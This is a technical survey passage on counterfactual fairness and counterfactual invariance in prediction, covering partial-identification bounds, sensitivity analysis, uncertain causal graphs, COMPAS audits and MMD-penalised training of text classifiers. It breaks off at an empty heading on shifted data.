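Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, start with a predictor, records of discrete variables and a known graph with no hidden common causes. The auditor chooses a profile, which is the set of facts about a person that the comparison conditions on. Wu, Zhang and Wu prove that the counterfactual acceptance rate is identified unless the profile includes a mediator between A and the prediction.

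Suppose the test score X is the only mediator. If the profile leaves it out, the auditor needs only the distribution of scores in the other group, which the records supply. If the profile includes a score of 65, the auditor needs to know what people who scored 65 in group 1 would have scored in group 0. That is the cross-world dependence, which no record contains. Wu, Zhang and Wu replace the unknown score with the least and the most favorable one:

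min P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, X = x′) ≤ P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | A = 1, X = x) ≤ max P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, X = x′)

where the minimum and maximum are over every possible score x′.

For example, suppose scores are either high or low and the university admits 80 percent of high scorers and 20 percent of low scorers, whatever their group. A low scorer from group 1 has a 20 percent chance of admission, and would have had a chance between 20 and 80 percent in group 0. The effect of group membership is therefore between 0 and 60 percentage points.

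These bounds are valid but can be much wider than necessary, because they ignore how common each score is. Suppose 90 percent of group 0 score high and 90 percent of group 1 score low. Then at least 80 percent of people would score high if they were in group 0 and low if they were in group 1, so at least 80/90 of the low scorers in group 1 would have scored high in group 0. Their chance of admission in group 0 would have been at least 73 percent, so the effect is between 53 and 60 points.

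To reach a verdict, the auditor sets a tolerance, which Wu, Zhang and Wu put at 0.05. The predictor is fair to a profile if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, and unfair if the whole interval lies beyond it on one side. Otherwise the data don't settle the matter. They checked the bounds on simulated data with known counterfactuals:

| Profile | Interval for the effect | True effect | Verdict |
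|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 to 0.399 | 0.328 | Unfair |
| 2 | 0.177 to 0.471 | 0.467 | Unfair |
| 3 | −0.082 to 0.147 | −0.038 | Undetermined |
| 4 | 0.145 to 0.374 | 0.145 | Unfair |

The third profile was in fact treated fairly, but the interval is too wide to show it. An interval that includes zero is evidence of fairness only if it is narrow. An interval from −0.01 to 0.02 would establish fairness within the tolerance, but one from −0.4 to 0.4 would be consistent with both fair treatment and a large disparity in either direction.

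Wu, Zhang and Wu also use the bounds to repair predictors. They choose new decisions that match the recorded outcomes as often as possible while keeping every interval within the tolerance. In the simulation, this kept the true effect below 0.05 for all four profiles. A logistic regression built on additive noise terms, as at Level 3, did badly because the simulated equations were not additive. For one profile, changing the group reversed all of its decisions.

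### Intervals for the COMPAS scores

Hidden common causes made the Berkeley records inconclusive, so a method that assumes there are none has limited use. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a method that allows for them. It takes records of discrete variables, one or more candidate graphs, and the effect the auditor wants to measure. It relies on a theorem that a U with a limited number of values can reproduce both the records and the effect, however complicated the real U is. For four yes-or-no variables linked by hidden causes, 17 values are enough. The method then repeatedly samples complete models that fit the records, calculates the effect in each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

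This range can be narrower than the worst-case bounds. Many models fit the records equally well, so how often the computer draws each one depends on the weights it started with, even with more records of the same kind. If those weights made extreme populations rare, the interval for the rejected applicants above would be narrower than 29 to 71 percent, even though the extremes would still be possible.

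Rho and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high. Their main intervals, in percentage points, were:

| Change | Effect on the chance of a high score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Other races to African American | Spurious | 23 to 28 |
| Under 30 to over 30 | Direct | −24 to 0.1 |
| Female to male | Indirect | −6 to 17 |

The interval for race adds the least information, although it looks the most conclusive. The graph that Rho and colleagues derived from the records and background knowledge has no path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by assumption. The entire observed gap of 25 points is therefore spurious, and the interval shows only the estimation error around it. Under this graph, the scores are counterfactually fair with respect to race. Rho and colleagues still regard the gap as evidence of bias,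 because an algorithm could infer something like a zip code and use it against Black defendants.

They also describe the direct effect of age as negative, but its interval barely includes zero. The total effect of age can be positive. For defendants under 30 with a misdemeanor charge and more than two prior offenses, being over 30 would have raised the chance of a high score by 3 to 37 percentage points. The interval for sex includes zero and is 23 percentage points wide, so it is compatible with either no effect or a large one.

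### Letting hidden confounding grow

Bounds that allow for any hidden cause are often too wide to use. An auditor can instead add hidden confounding a little at a time and see how much it takes to overturn a conclusion. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, do this with the law-school data. In their initial model, race affects college grades (G) and the entrance exam score (L), grades also affect the exam score, and the two error terms are independent. They train a predictor on the error terms, which is fair if the model is right. Then they suppose that the errors have a correlation p, perhaps because a good school raises both. For each value of p, they take four steps:

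1. Refit the equations to the records with the correlation fixed at p.
2. Use the refitted equations to calculate each student's counterfactual grades and exam score.
3. Recover the error terms from those counterfactual values with the original equations, as the predictor would.
4. Average the squared difference between the actual and counterfactual predictions.

The method plots unfairness against the correlation p. An expert then judges whether the correlation needed to produce unacceptable unfairness is plausible. With more than two error terms, the method searches for the combination of correlations, up to a chosen limit, that produces the most unfairness.

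In the law-school data, unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. A British survey of health service staff gave a similar curve. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the jump and that numerical instability caused the final rise. They report that the fair predictor was less unfair than two ordinary predictors at every level of confounding. However, they measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness by their distance from the fair predictor's output, not by how much their predictions changed with race. On that measure, a predictor that gave everyone the same score would count as unfair.

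The low curves are also less reassuring than they look, because this sort of confounding should do no harm in these models. In linear form, the equations are

G = αA + e_G and L = βA + γG + e_L

If the errors are correlated, a regression of L on A and G makes the coefficient on G too large by k and the coefficient on A too small by kα. When A rises by one, G changes by α, so the two mistakes cancel and the predictor stays exactly fair for every p. The same cancellation occurs with the polynomial equations in the study, so the reported unfairness must come from numerical error or from the fitting procedure's penalty on large coefficients.

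Hidden confounding does matter if the modeler permits the path through grades. Suppose group membership lowers grades by one unit and directly lowers the exam score by one unit, and the hidden correlation makes k = 0.5. The regression estimate of the direct effect is then only −0.5. A predictor that keeps the difference in grades and corrects for the estimated direct effect would remove only half of the true direct effect.

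The correlation p links the errors of two variables in the same world, while ρ links one variable's errors across different worlds. Additive equations implicitly set ρ to 1. A flat curve for p therefore doesn't show that the result is robust to a wrong value of ρ. To test that, the auditor would also have to vary ρ, as in the earlier calculation of our applicant's chance of reaching 70 points.

### Several candidate models

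Experts may propose a few specific models instead of a range of correlations. Requiring exact fairness under all of them is usually too strict. Suppose one expert attributes ten points of a test-score gap to group membership and another attributes nine. Under the ten-point model, a fair predictor must treat a 65 in group 1 like a 75 in group 0. Under the nine-point model, it must treat the same 65 like a 74. So 75 and 74 must receive the same prediction in group 0. The same argument applies to every pair of adjacent scores, so if scores are whole numbers, only a constant predictor is fair under both models.

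Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, therefore relax the requirement. A predictor f is approximately fair if, for every record and under every candidate model,

P(|f(X(a), a) − f(X(a′), a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest acceptable change in the prediction, and δ is the acceptable probability of a larger change. In the example, if a predictor adds 9.5 points to the scores of group 1, its predictions change by half a point under either model, so it passes with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.

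Russell and colleagues train such predictors by adding a penalty whenever a prediction changes by more than ε under any of the models. They increase the weight of the penalty until 95 percent of individuals meet the condition, which is looser than the definition. The finished predictor doesn't need to infer U for new people because counterfactuals are used only in training. Russell and colleagues reject averaging the fair predictors from different models because the average could be unfair under every model.

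They tested the method on the law-school data, using Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 and Level 3 models together, and on COMPAS data, using two models that differed in some arrows. As ε shrank, accuracy fell from that of an unconstrained predictor toward that of a constant one. Some tests set δ to 0.5, which lets a prediction change by more than ε half the time, so a predictor can count as "approximately fair" under a very weak guarantee.

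A reviewer for NIPS, which published the method, objected that the method still needs a finite list of candidate models. The objection is sound, because if the true model is not on the list, a predictor that is fair under every listed model may still be unfair.

Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models*, instead merge the experts' graphs by having the experts vote on each arrow and by removing A and its descendants. Voting can produce a loop. If three experts propose P → Q → R, Q → R → P and R → P → Q, the arrows P → Q, Q → R and R → P each win by two votes to one. An earlier theorem shows that no voting rule avoids loops while accepting every possible graph, treating all arrows alike and giving no expert complete control. Zennaro and Ivanovska give up treating all arrows alike. They consider arrows in order of their distance from the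 prediction and skip any that would close a loop. If the experts vote before A and its descendants are removed, the merged graph can retain a feature that one of the experts believes A affects.

### When the graph is only partly known

Causal discovery algorithms try to learn a graph from the records, mostly by testing which variables are independent of which others. Several graphs often imply the same independences, and the differences can determine which features a fair predictor may use. Let A be disability, B occupation and C savings:

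| Graph | What it would mean | Features that A does not affect |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | Disability limits occupation, which determines savings | None |
| A ← B → C | Occupation affects both disability and savings | B and C |
| A ← B ← C | Savings affect occupation, which affects disability | B and C |
| A → B ← C | Disability and savings both affect occupation | C |

In the first three graphs, disability and savings are associated, but not among people with the same occupation. No amount of data on these three variables can distinguish those graphs. Reversing the arrow between A and B in A → B → C makes both features permissible without changing the records.

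Reversing the arrow between B and C gives A → B ← C, in which savings are permissible. An algorithm can detect this reversal from data, because disability and savings would be independent overall but associated among people with the same occupation. In a small sample, however, it could mistakenly infer the reversed arrow, and a lender would then use savings in the false belief that disability does not affect them.

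In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Aoqi Zuo and colleagues sort features by whether they descend from A in the remaining graphs. A definite descendant descends from A in all of these graphs, a definite non-descendant in none, and a possible descendant in some but not all. If the data leave only the first three graphs in the table, B and C are possible descendants. If the analyst also knows that nothing in the graph causes A, only A → B → C remains, and both become definite descendants.

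Listing every graph would take too long with many variables, so Zuo and colleagues give a shortcut. For each feature, they find the neighbors of A that could be the first step on a causal path from A to the feature. If there are none, the feature is a definite non-descendant. If A has a known arrow to one of those neighbors, or if two of them are not connected to each other, the feature is a definite descendant. The second condition works because arrows from two unconnected neighbors into A would make A a collider, which the algorithm would have detected, so at least one arrow must point out of A.

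Their cautious predictor uses only definite non-descendants of the protected attribute A, while a relaxed version adds the possible descendants. On simulated graphs with ten variables, changing A moved the relaxed predictor's output by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.200 for a predictor that merely omitted A. In records of 395 students, with sex as the protected attribute, they assumed that nothing causes sex. The algorithm then classified study time, going out and two measures of drinking as descendants of sex. Leaving these out barely changed the accuracy of predicted grades. This predictor has zero unfairness by construction, provided that the learned graph is right and there are no hidden common causes.

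Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, keep the descendants of A as inputs and bound the resulting unfairness. They calculate bounds like those of Wu, Zhang and Wu for every possible set of descendants, then adjust the predictor until even the worst case is within a tolerance. They need only the part of the graph around A, which limits the effect of errors elsewhere in the graph.

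Uncertainty about the graph makes the intervals less conclusive. In one simulation, the true effects for four profiles were 0.186, −0.055, 0.211 and 0.146, all larger in magnitude than the tolerance of 0.05. The bounds contained all four, but only the interval for the first, 0.173 to 0.446, excluded zero. After adjustment, measured unfairness was still slightly above 0.05 in three of four simulated settings. On COMPAS data, Su and colleagues report that unfairness fell from 0.232 to 0.048. They computed those figures by treating a randomly chosen graph from the learned set as the true one, so the result does not test whether the set contains the true graph.

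Valério and colleagues include uncertainty about the graph in the audit. They resample the records, usually 100 times, run a discovery algorithm on each sample and list every graph it allows. They then fit linear equations for each graph, calculate everyone's counterfactuals and count how many predictions switch. They report the average switch rate and a range that covers 95 percent of the graphs.

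In simulated data with no background knowledge, changing A from 0 to 1 switched an average of 20 percent of a logistic regression's negative predictions to positive, with a range of 0 to 60 percent. Requiring A to come before the other variables raised the average to 58 percent and narrowed the range to between 50 and 67 percent. The first average combined graphs in which A affects the features with graphs in which it does not, so it described neither case.

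For COMPAS, they trained three classifiers to predict reoffending without using race, and allowed no causes of race, age or sex in the causal graphs. Among white defendants whom the classifiers predicted would not reoffend, between 27 and 42 percent, depending on the classifier, would have been predicted to reoffend if they had been Black. The range across graphs was narrow for each classifier, and for one classifier every graph gave 28.8 percent. However, all the graphs came from an algorithm that assumes no hidden common causes, and all used linear equations.

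Rho and colleagues allowed for hidden common causes in records from the same Florida county and used a graph in which race has no effect on the COMPAS score. The two audits examined different predictions, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But if race affects none of a classifier's inputs, changing race cannot alter any of its predictions. Neither audit's interval accounts for the possibility that the other's assumption about hidden causes is correct.

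## Counterfactual invariance in causal, anti-causal, confounded and selected data

The COMPAS audits worked with a few named variables, such as age and prior offenses. A film review is a string of words, and nobody can write equations for how it would have read if the film had belonged to another genre. People who build text classifiers often use a simpler method called a stress test, in which they change a detail that should not matter and see whether the prediction changes. For example, a program that judges whether restaurant reviews are favorable should give the same answer for "tasty Indian food" as for "tasty Mexican food".

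Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned the idea into a definition. Let Z be the nuisance attribute, and let X(z) be the input that would have arisen if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that a predictor f gives the same output whichever value Z takes:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′, almost everywhere

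"Almost everywhere" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. A stress test checks the equation for one pair of texts, assuming the edited text is what the writer would have produced under the other value of Z.

When Z is race or sex, this is the almost-sure version of counterfactual fairness, but the approach differs. FairLearning needs a causal model to infer U for each person. Veitch and colleagues ask what must be true of an invariant predictor in ordinary data, where each case has a recorded X, Y and Z. They don't infer U or construct X(z).

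### Three parts of an input

A text reflects its topic, its tone, the skill of its writer and much else, and listing all of these causes would be hopeless. Veitch and colleagues avoid the list by sorting the content of X according to its causal connections with Z and Y alone. This gives three parts, for which the letters here are W, V and T:

- W is the part that Z does not affect. It may be a cause or an effect of Y.
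- V is the part that Z may affect but that has no causal connection with Y.
- T is the part tied to both.

*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the division with wildlife photographs, where Y is the species and Z is the habitat. The animal is W, the snow or grass behind it is V, and features of the animal that depend on its habitat, such as the color of a bear's fur, are T.

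Veitch and colleagues prove that if Z is discrete, X always contains a W such that f is invariant exactly when f(X) is a function of W. W doesn't have to be a separate set of words or pixels. In the earlier example where X = 2Z + N, W is whether X is even.

That proof guarantees less than it seems to, because W may be a constant. If we treat a whole review as one discrete variable that genre affects, the theorem of Fawkes and Evans described earlier applies, and in almost all models only constant predictors are invariant. The approach is useful only if reviews contain something that genre does not affect and that a program can separate from the rest. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, state a similar requirement. They assume that Y affects X only through one component, and that some function of X recovers this component exactly. They find this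 plausible for pneumonia in chest X-rays, since a patient's sex has little effect on how the disease looks. It is not plausible for heart conditions in electrocardiograms when Z is age, because the same condition looks very different in a child and an adult.

### Two kinds of review

In the first of Veitch and colleagues' two main examples, a shop's website predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. X is the text, Y is the number of votes and Z is the review's sentiment. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction. Visitors read the text and then vote, so X causes Y, and this is causal prediction. If enthusiastic reviewers write longer and more detailed reviews, and visitors find the detail helpful, the detail belongs to T.

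In the second example, X is the text of a film review, Y is its star rating and Z is the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so Y causes X and prediction is anti-causal. Replacing the name of Adam Sandler, a comic actor, with that of Hugh Grant, who is known for romances, should not change the predicted rating.

Predictors tend to use V in both cases, although V has no causal connection with Y, because V reveals Z, and Z may be associated with Y through confounding or selection, which are unrelated to the text. As an example of confounding, if books get more positive reviews than other products, and book buyers click "helpful" more readily, then product type is a common cause of sentiment and votes. As an example of selection, suppose the training data include only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films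 do, horror will be associated with high ratings in the sample.

It isn't always obvious whether a text causes its label or the label causes the text, a distinction Eisenstein (2022) calls "vexed" in *Informativeness and Invariance*. The text is an effect if the writer had the label in mind, and a cause if an annotator read the finished text and assigned the label. Kaddour and colleagues list review sentiment classification as anti-causal, while *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) treats content moderation as causal. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) recommends that researchers record the direction when they collect the data, since later users may be unable to recover it.

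The direction also determines what it means to change Z. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. In one well-known dataset, sentences with a negation word are much more likely to be contradictions, and Veitch and colleagues treat negation there as a nuisance attribute. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object to treating such words like a director's name in a film review. The name is irrelevant to whether the review is favorable, but a reader needs the "not" in "The differential will not grow" to tell whether the sentence contradicts an earlier one.

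The two positions are compatible because they concern different changes. The people who wrote this dataset received the label first and then wrote a sentence to fit it. In the anti-causal graph, changing Z therefore changes the sentence but keeps the label. A writer who avoided negation would have written a different contradiction, perhaps "The differential will shrink", and an invariant program should give the same answer for both sentences. Deleting "not" from the finished sentence also changes the correct label, so it does not test this kind of invariance.

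### Anti-causal data

An invariant predictor is a function of W, so if W is independent of Z, or independent of Z given Y, the prediction is too. The graph determines which independence holds, by the path-blocking rules from the first section.

In anti-causal data, the arrows are Y → W, Z → V and Y → T ← Z. Y and Z may also be linked by a hidden common cause, by selection into the sample, or by both. The only arrow that touches W comes from Y, so every path from Z to W must end with Y → W. Because that arrow points away from Y, Y is never a collider on such a path, and conditioning on Y blocks it. Therefore:

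*In anti-causal data, f(X) is independent of Z given Y.*

This holds whether the link between Y and Z comes from confounding or selection, and whether or not T is present. For a protected attribute, the result is equalized odds.

Suppose that 70 percent of reviews of romantic comedies are favorable and 30 percent of reviews of horror films are. An invariant classifier recognizes 90 percent of favorable reviews and wrongly flags 10 percent of unfavorable ones as favorable. By the result above, both rates are the same in the two genres. The shares it flags as favorable are

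0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66% for romantic comedies

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34% for horror films

The gap of 32 points comes entirely from the ratings. Changing a film's genre while keeping the reviewer's opinion the same would not change any prediction. A developer who penalized unequal rates during training would therefore penalize this classifier for a difference in the ratings.

No invariant classifier can make the rates equal and still be useful. If it flags a share h of favorable reviews and a share m of unfavorable ones in each genre, the gap between the genres' rates is (h − m)(0.7 − 0.3), which is zero only if h = m. The classifier then flags favorable and unfavorable reviews equally often, so its output carries no information about the rating. Other classifiers can equalize the rates by being stricter with romantic comedies, but their predictions then depend on genre. Makar and D'Amour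 prove a general version for predicted probabilities. When Y and Z are associated, the best predictor based on the recoverable component cannot be independent of Z if its average prediction differs between the two labels.

Z must also not be a cause of Y. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to clinical notes from several hospitals, where Z is the hospital and Y is whether a note mentions drug abuse. Its graph has an arrow from Z to Y. Taken literally, the arrow means that a different hospital would have changed the label and, in anti-causal data, the wording that follows from the label. W could not then include that wording, and an invariant predictor would have almost nothing to predict from. But in the paper's example, one hospital deliberately collects notes that are likely to mention drug abuse. This is selection, which changes how many such notes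 are in the sample but not what any note says, so the result above still applies.

### Causal data with confounding

When X causes Y, the arrows are W → Y, Z → T → Y and Z → V. Confounding adds a hidden common cause U, with Z ← U → Y. The only arrow that touches W points into Y, so every path from W to Z goes through Y and then to T or U. T and U also have arrows into Y, so Y is a collider on every such path and blocks it unless we condition on Y or on anything Y affects.

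*In causal data without selection, f(X) is independent of Z.*

Confounding and T are allowed. Selection is not, because sample membership would then be an effect of Y, and analyzing only the sample conditions on that membership. For a protected attribute, the result is demographic parity.

Suppose half the reviews on a website are of books and half are of shoes. Ninety percent of the book reviews are positive, compared with 10 percent of the shoe reviews. Half the reviews are detailed and half are brief, regardless of product or sentiment. The share of reviews that visitors find helpful is 90 percent for detailed book reviews, 50 percent for brief book reviews, 50 percent for detailed shoe reviews and 10 percent for brief shoe reviews. For now, the text reveals the sentiment and the level of detail but not the product.

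A classifier that flags every detailed review as helpful is invariant to sentiment, and it flags the same share of positive and negative reviews, 50 percent. But among the reviews that visitors found helpful, it flags 65 percent of the positive ones and 79 percent of the negative ones. A negative review is probably about shoes, which attract fewer votes, so if visitors found it helpful, the detail is more likely to be the reason. Requiring equalized odds here would penalize the classifier even though it is invariant.

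### Causal data with selection

Selection creates the path W → Y → S ← Z, where S is membership in the sample. Everyone in the data has S = 1, so this path is open, and W is associated with Z. Conditioning on Y closes it, because Y is the middle of a chain. But the same step could open two other paths on which Y is a collider, W → Y ← T ← Z and W → Y ← U → Z. The result therefore has two extra conditions. There must be no confounding, which removes U, and the association between Y and Z must be purely spurious, which is meant to remove T. Veitch and colleagues define a purely spurious association as one for which

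Y is independent of X given W and Z

In other words, among cases with the same Z, only W carries information about Y.

*In causal data with selection, no confounding and a purely spurious association, f(X) is independent of Z given Y.*

The formal condition is slightly too weak for this purpose. Let W and Z be independent fair coin flips, let T be an exact copy of Z, and let Y = 1 whenever W or T is 1. Once W and Z are known, X adds no information about Y, so the condition is satisfied. The predictor f(X) = W is invariant, and there is no confounding. Yet among cases with Y = 1, W is always 1 when Z = 0 but only half the time when Z = 1. The result holds only if the graph has no causal path from Z to Y. Anthis and Veitch read the assumption this way, writing that it excludes the third component of X.

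A version of the earlier example without the two types of product illustrates this result. Visitors now find 80 percent of detailed reviews and 20 percent of brief ones helpful, whatever their sentiment, and the dataset omits half of the negative, unhelpful reviews. Out of every 100 negative reviews, 75 remain, and 45 of these are detailed. The classifier that flags detailed reviews therefore flags 60 percent of the negative reviews in the dataset and 50 percent of the positive ones, even though sentiment has no effect on detail. Among helpful reviews, it flags 80 percent of both the negative and the positive ones.

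The classifiers in this table are all invariant:

| Data | Groups compared | Flagged overall | Flagged when Y = 1 | Flagged when Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Romantic comedy, horror | 66%, 34% | 90%, 90% | 10%, 10% |
| Causal, confounded | Positive, negative | 50%, 50% | 65%, 79% | 21%, 35% |
| Causal, selected | Positive, negative | 50%, 60% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% |

The last two rows involve the same classifier, which flags detailed reviews, and the same causal direction. They differ only in why sentiment and helpfulness are associated, and a developer could not tell from the text of the reviews which row applies. The developer has to know how the data came about before choosing an independence to test or to build into a training penalty. Satisfying the right independence is also necessary but not sufficient for a predictor to be invariant.

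### When W is itself associated with Z

Veitch and colleagues say the main limitation of their paper is its restrictive causal structures. In particular, their graphs contain no common cause of W and Z. If there is one, they write, enforcing the independence throws away more information than invariance requires.

Their own example of confounding has this problem. A book review usually makes clear that it is about a book. Changing the reviewer's sentiment would not change the product, so the mention of the product belongs to W. But U, the type of product, now affects both W and Z, and no collider blocks the path W ← U → Z. In the numerical example, a classifier that flags every book review as helpful is invariant to sentiment, yet it flags 90 percent of positive reviews and 10 percent of negative ones. Forcing those rates to be equal would prevent the classifier from relying on the product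 in this way, although the product is a legitimate and useful predictor of votes.

Fawkes and Evans offer a solution when the common cause is recorded. They prove that an invariant prediction is independent of Z given any valid adjustment set, which is a set of variables that an analyst could control for to calculate the average effect of Z on the prediction. In a graph, such a set blocks every non-causal path from Z to the prediction and contains no descendants of the variables on the causal paths. Here the type of product is a valid adjustment set. The classifier flags every book review and no shoe reviews, whether they are positive or negative, so it passes this test.

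The rule reproduces all three results above, extends to other graphs and does not require Z to be discrete. It still depends on knowing the graph and having recorded the right variables. For example, a website could easily record the type of product but is unlikely to record the reviewer's mood.

### Useful information that invariance excludes

T causes a different problem, because here the definition of counterfactual invariance requires a predictor to discard information. Suppose that the only informative phrase in a set of film reviews is "I laughed throughout", and that reviewers write it exactly when the film is a comedy and they liked it. The phrase then proves that the rating is favorable. But the reviewer would not have written it about a horror film they liked just as much, so a predictor that uses the phrase is not invariant to genre, and only constant predictors are. Veitch and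 colleagues use the same structure, with X = 1 when Y and Z are both 1, to show that an invariant predictor may ignore evidence that would help under every association between Y and Z.

They leave the analyst to decide whether an association that runs through T is spurious. A film site might let its program use the phrase. Eisenstein argues more generally that defining spuriousness requires knowledge of the subject. The sentiment of a film review, for example, should be invariant to who acted in the film but need not be independent of it, since some actors appear in better films than others.

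The independence results are also hard to apply to tasks such as question answering, where Y is a sequence of words rather than a rating. Conditioning on Y would mean comparing cases that have exactly the same correct answer, and each answer may appear only once. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* suggests that requiring invariance of the prediction errors or of calibration may be better in such cases. It also points out that Z may be unrecorded. A developer might want a program to be invariant to a writer's dialect but know only where the writer lives, and a prediction that is independent of location could still depend on dialect.

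## Training invariant predictors and how they fare when the data shift

A developer can use ordinary records to check whether a prediction is independent of Z, either overall or among cases with the same label. If they know which of these conditions an invariant predictor must meet, they can train a model toward it without producing counterfactual texts. Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the model's outputs depart from the condition.

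### Two penalties

The penalty needs a distance between two distributions of outputs, and they use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel, a function k that is large when two outputs are close and small when they are far apart. If s and s′ are independent draws from one distribution, and t and t′ are independent draws from the other, then

MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2E[k(s, t)]

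The maximum mean discrepancy compares the average similarity within each distribution to the average similarity between them. If the distributions are the same, the terms cancel. With the Gaussian kernel that Veitch and colleagues use, the terms cancel only if the distributions are the same.

For binary Y and Z, the two penalties are

marginal = MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1))

conditional = the sum, over y = 0 and y = 1, of MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = y), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = y))

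If the outputs are yes or no, and the kernel is 1 for equal outputs and 1/2 for different ones, MMD is the gap between the two groups' rates of "yes". The invariant film classifier from earlier, which flagged 66 percent of romantic comedies and 34 percent of horror films as favorably reviewed, has a marginal penalty of 0.32 and a conditional penalty of 0. The classifier that flagged detailed product reviews in the confounded data has a marginal penalty of 0 and a conditional penalty of about 0.29. The wrong penalty therefore pushes each classifier away from a solution that is already invariant.

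Training minimizes

prediction error + λ × penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The rule is to use the marginal penalty if X causes Y and confounding links Y to Z, and the conditional penalty if the data are anti-causal or the link comes from selection. Training requires a record of Z for each case, but the finished model needs only X. If λ is too large, the model gives every case the same output, which makes both penalties zero.

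Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to choose an independence condition from the data when the causal structure is unknown. They use records from several environments, such as hospitals. During training, their method measures how badly the model violates each of three candidate conditions and shifts weight toward the one the model can satisfy while still predicting well. They argue that satisfying a wrong condition requires discarding predictive information.

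This does not solve the problem for a nuisance attribute, because a condition that a useful model can satisfy may still be the wrong one. For example, a film classifier can equalize its rates across genres and stay fairly accurate by being stricter with romantic comedies. An environment also differs from a nuisance attribute. Veitch and colleagues point out that the quality of a review need not be invariant to the website it appeared on.

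### Tests on altered reviews

The 2021 experiments used BERT, an early language model, and Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry. In the first experiment, the model predicted whether a review gave at least four stars. Veitch and colleagues added an artificial cue by attaching one of two meaningless suffixes, chosen by a coin flip Z, to common words such as "the". They then resampled the reviews so that Z equaled the label in only 30 percent of them. This left 13,315 training reviews in which the suffix predicted the rating but had nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion.

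Swapping the suffixes produces exact counterfactuals. With the conditional penalty, which is the right one for these anti-causal data, the swap changed as few as 1.4 percent of predicted labels, compared with 2.8 percent at best with the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty could also make predictions insensitive to the suffix, but only with very low accuracy. This is expected because the two suffixes had the same 70 and 30 percent shares of favorable reviews as the two film genres, and no useful invariant classifier could equalize the rates for those genres.

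The next experiment used the reviews' real wording, with Z as a high or low star rating, standing for sentiment. There were two tasks:

- In the anti-causal task, the model predicted whether the product had the category tag "Clothing". Veitch and colleagues selected reviews so that the tag was associated with sentiment.
- In the causal task, the model predicted whether a review had many "helpful" votes. They created the association by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews.

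The thresholds make the label depend directly on Z instead of on a hidden common cause. The marginal condition still holds, because Y remains a collider between Z and W, the part of the text that Z does not affect. But dropping some reviews that had no votes introduces a little selection.

The test replaced positive adjectives in the reviews with negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to this change in both tasks. The marginal penalty made the anti-causal model more sensitive than it was with no penalty. These edits are only rough counterfactuals, since an angry review about a zipper that broke still describes the failure after its adjectives are reversed.

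### What stays the same when the association changes

A model that relies on a spurious association may fail on data where that association differs. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest expected error in the training data also has the lowest expected error of any invariant predictor in the new data. The error can be squared error or cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicted probabilities.

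The theorem covers shifts between "causally compatible" distributions, which have the same causal graph and overall distribution of Y but may differ in the distribution of the confounder or in the rule that selects cases. For example, a website might sell a different mix of products, or a dataset might include films with few reviews.

An invariant predictor can use only W, and the best one predicts the average of Y given W. The proof shows that this average does not change. In anti-causal data, Bayes' rule gives

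P(Y | W) ∝ P(W | Y) P(Y)

P(W | Y) stays the same because the shift does not alter how the label produces W, and P(Y) stays the same by assumption. The film classifier that correctly classifies 90 percent of favorable reviews and 90 percent of unfavorable ones therefore remains 90 percent accurate, whatever the association between genre and rating. The accuracy of a classifier that labels every romantic comedy favorable and every horror film unfavorable falls from 70 percent in the original data to 30 percent if the association reverses.

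A similar argument covers causal data with selection, provided there is no confounding and the association is purely spurious. Causal data with confounding and no selection need a purely spurious association and additive effects as well:

Y = g(W) + h(U) + noise

where U is the confounder and the noise averages zero for every W. Without additivity, the relationship between W and Y can itself change. Suppose that half of all reviews are detailed, and that visitors find 90 percent of detailed book reviews helpful but only 10 percent of brief ones. For shoes, the figures are reversed. If 90 percent of reviews are of books, 82 percent of detailed reviews are helpful. If only 10 percent are of books, 18 percent are. Half of all reviews are helpful in both cases, so the shift is causally compatible, but the best prediction from detail has reversed.

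With additive effects, the average of Y given W is g(W) plus the average of h(U). Keeping the distribution of Y fixed keeps the second term fixed, which makes the guarantee narrower than it looks. If there are only two types of product and they differ in their effect on votes, the average of h(U) can stay the same only if the mix of products does, so the theorem covers no shift in the confounder. It can cover such a shift only when the confounder has more than two values.

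### Results on shifted data

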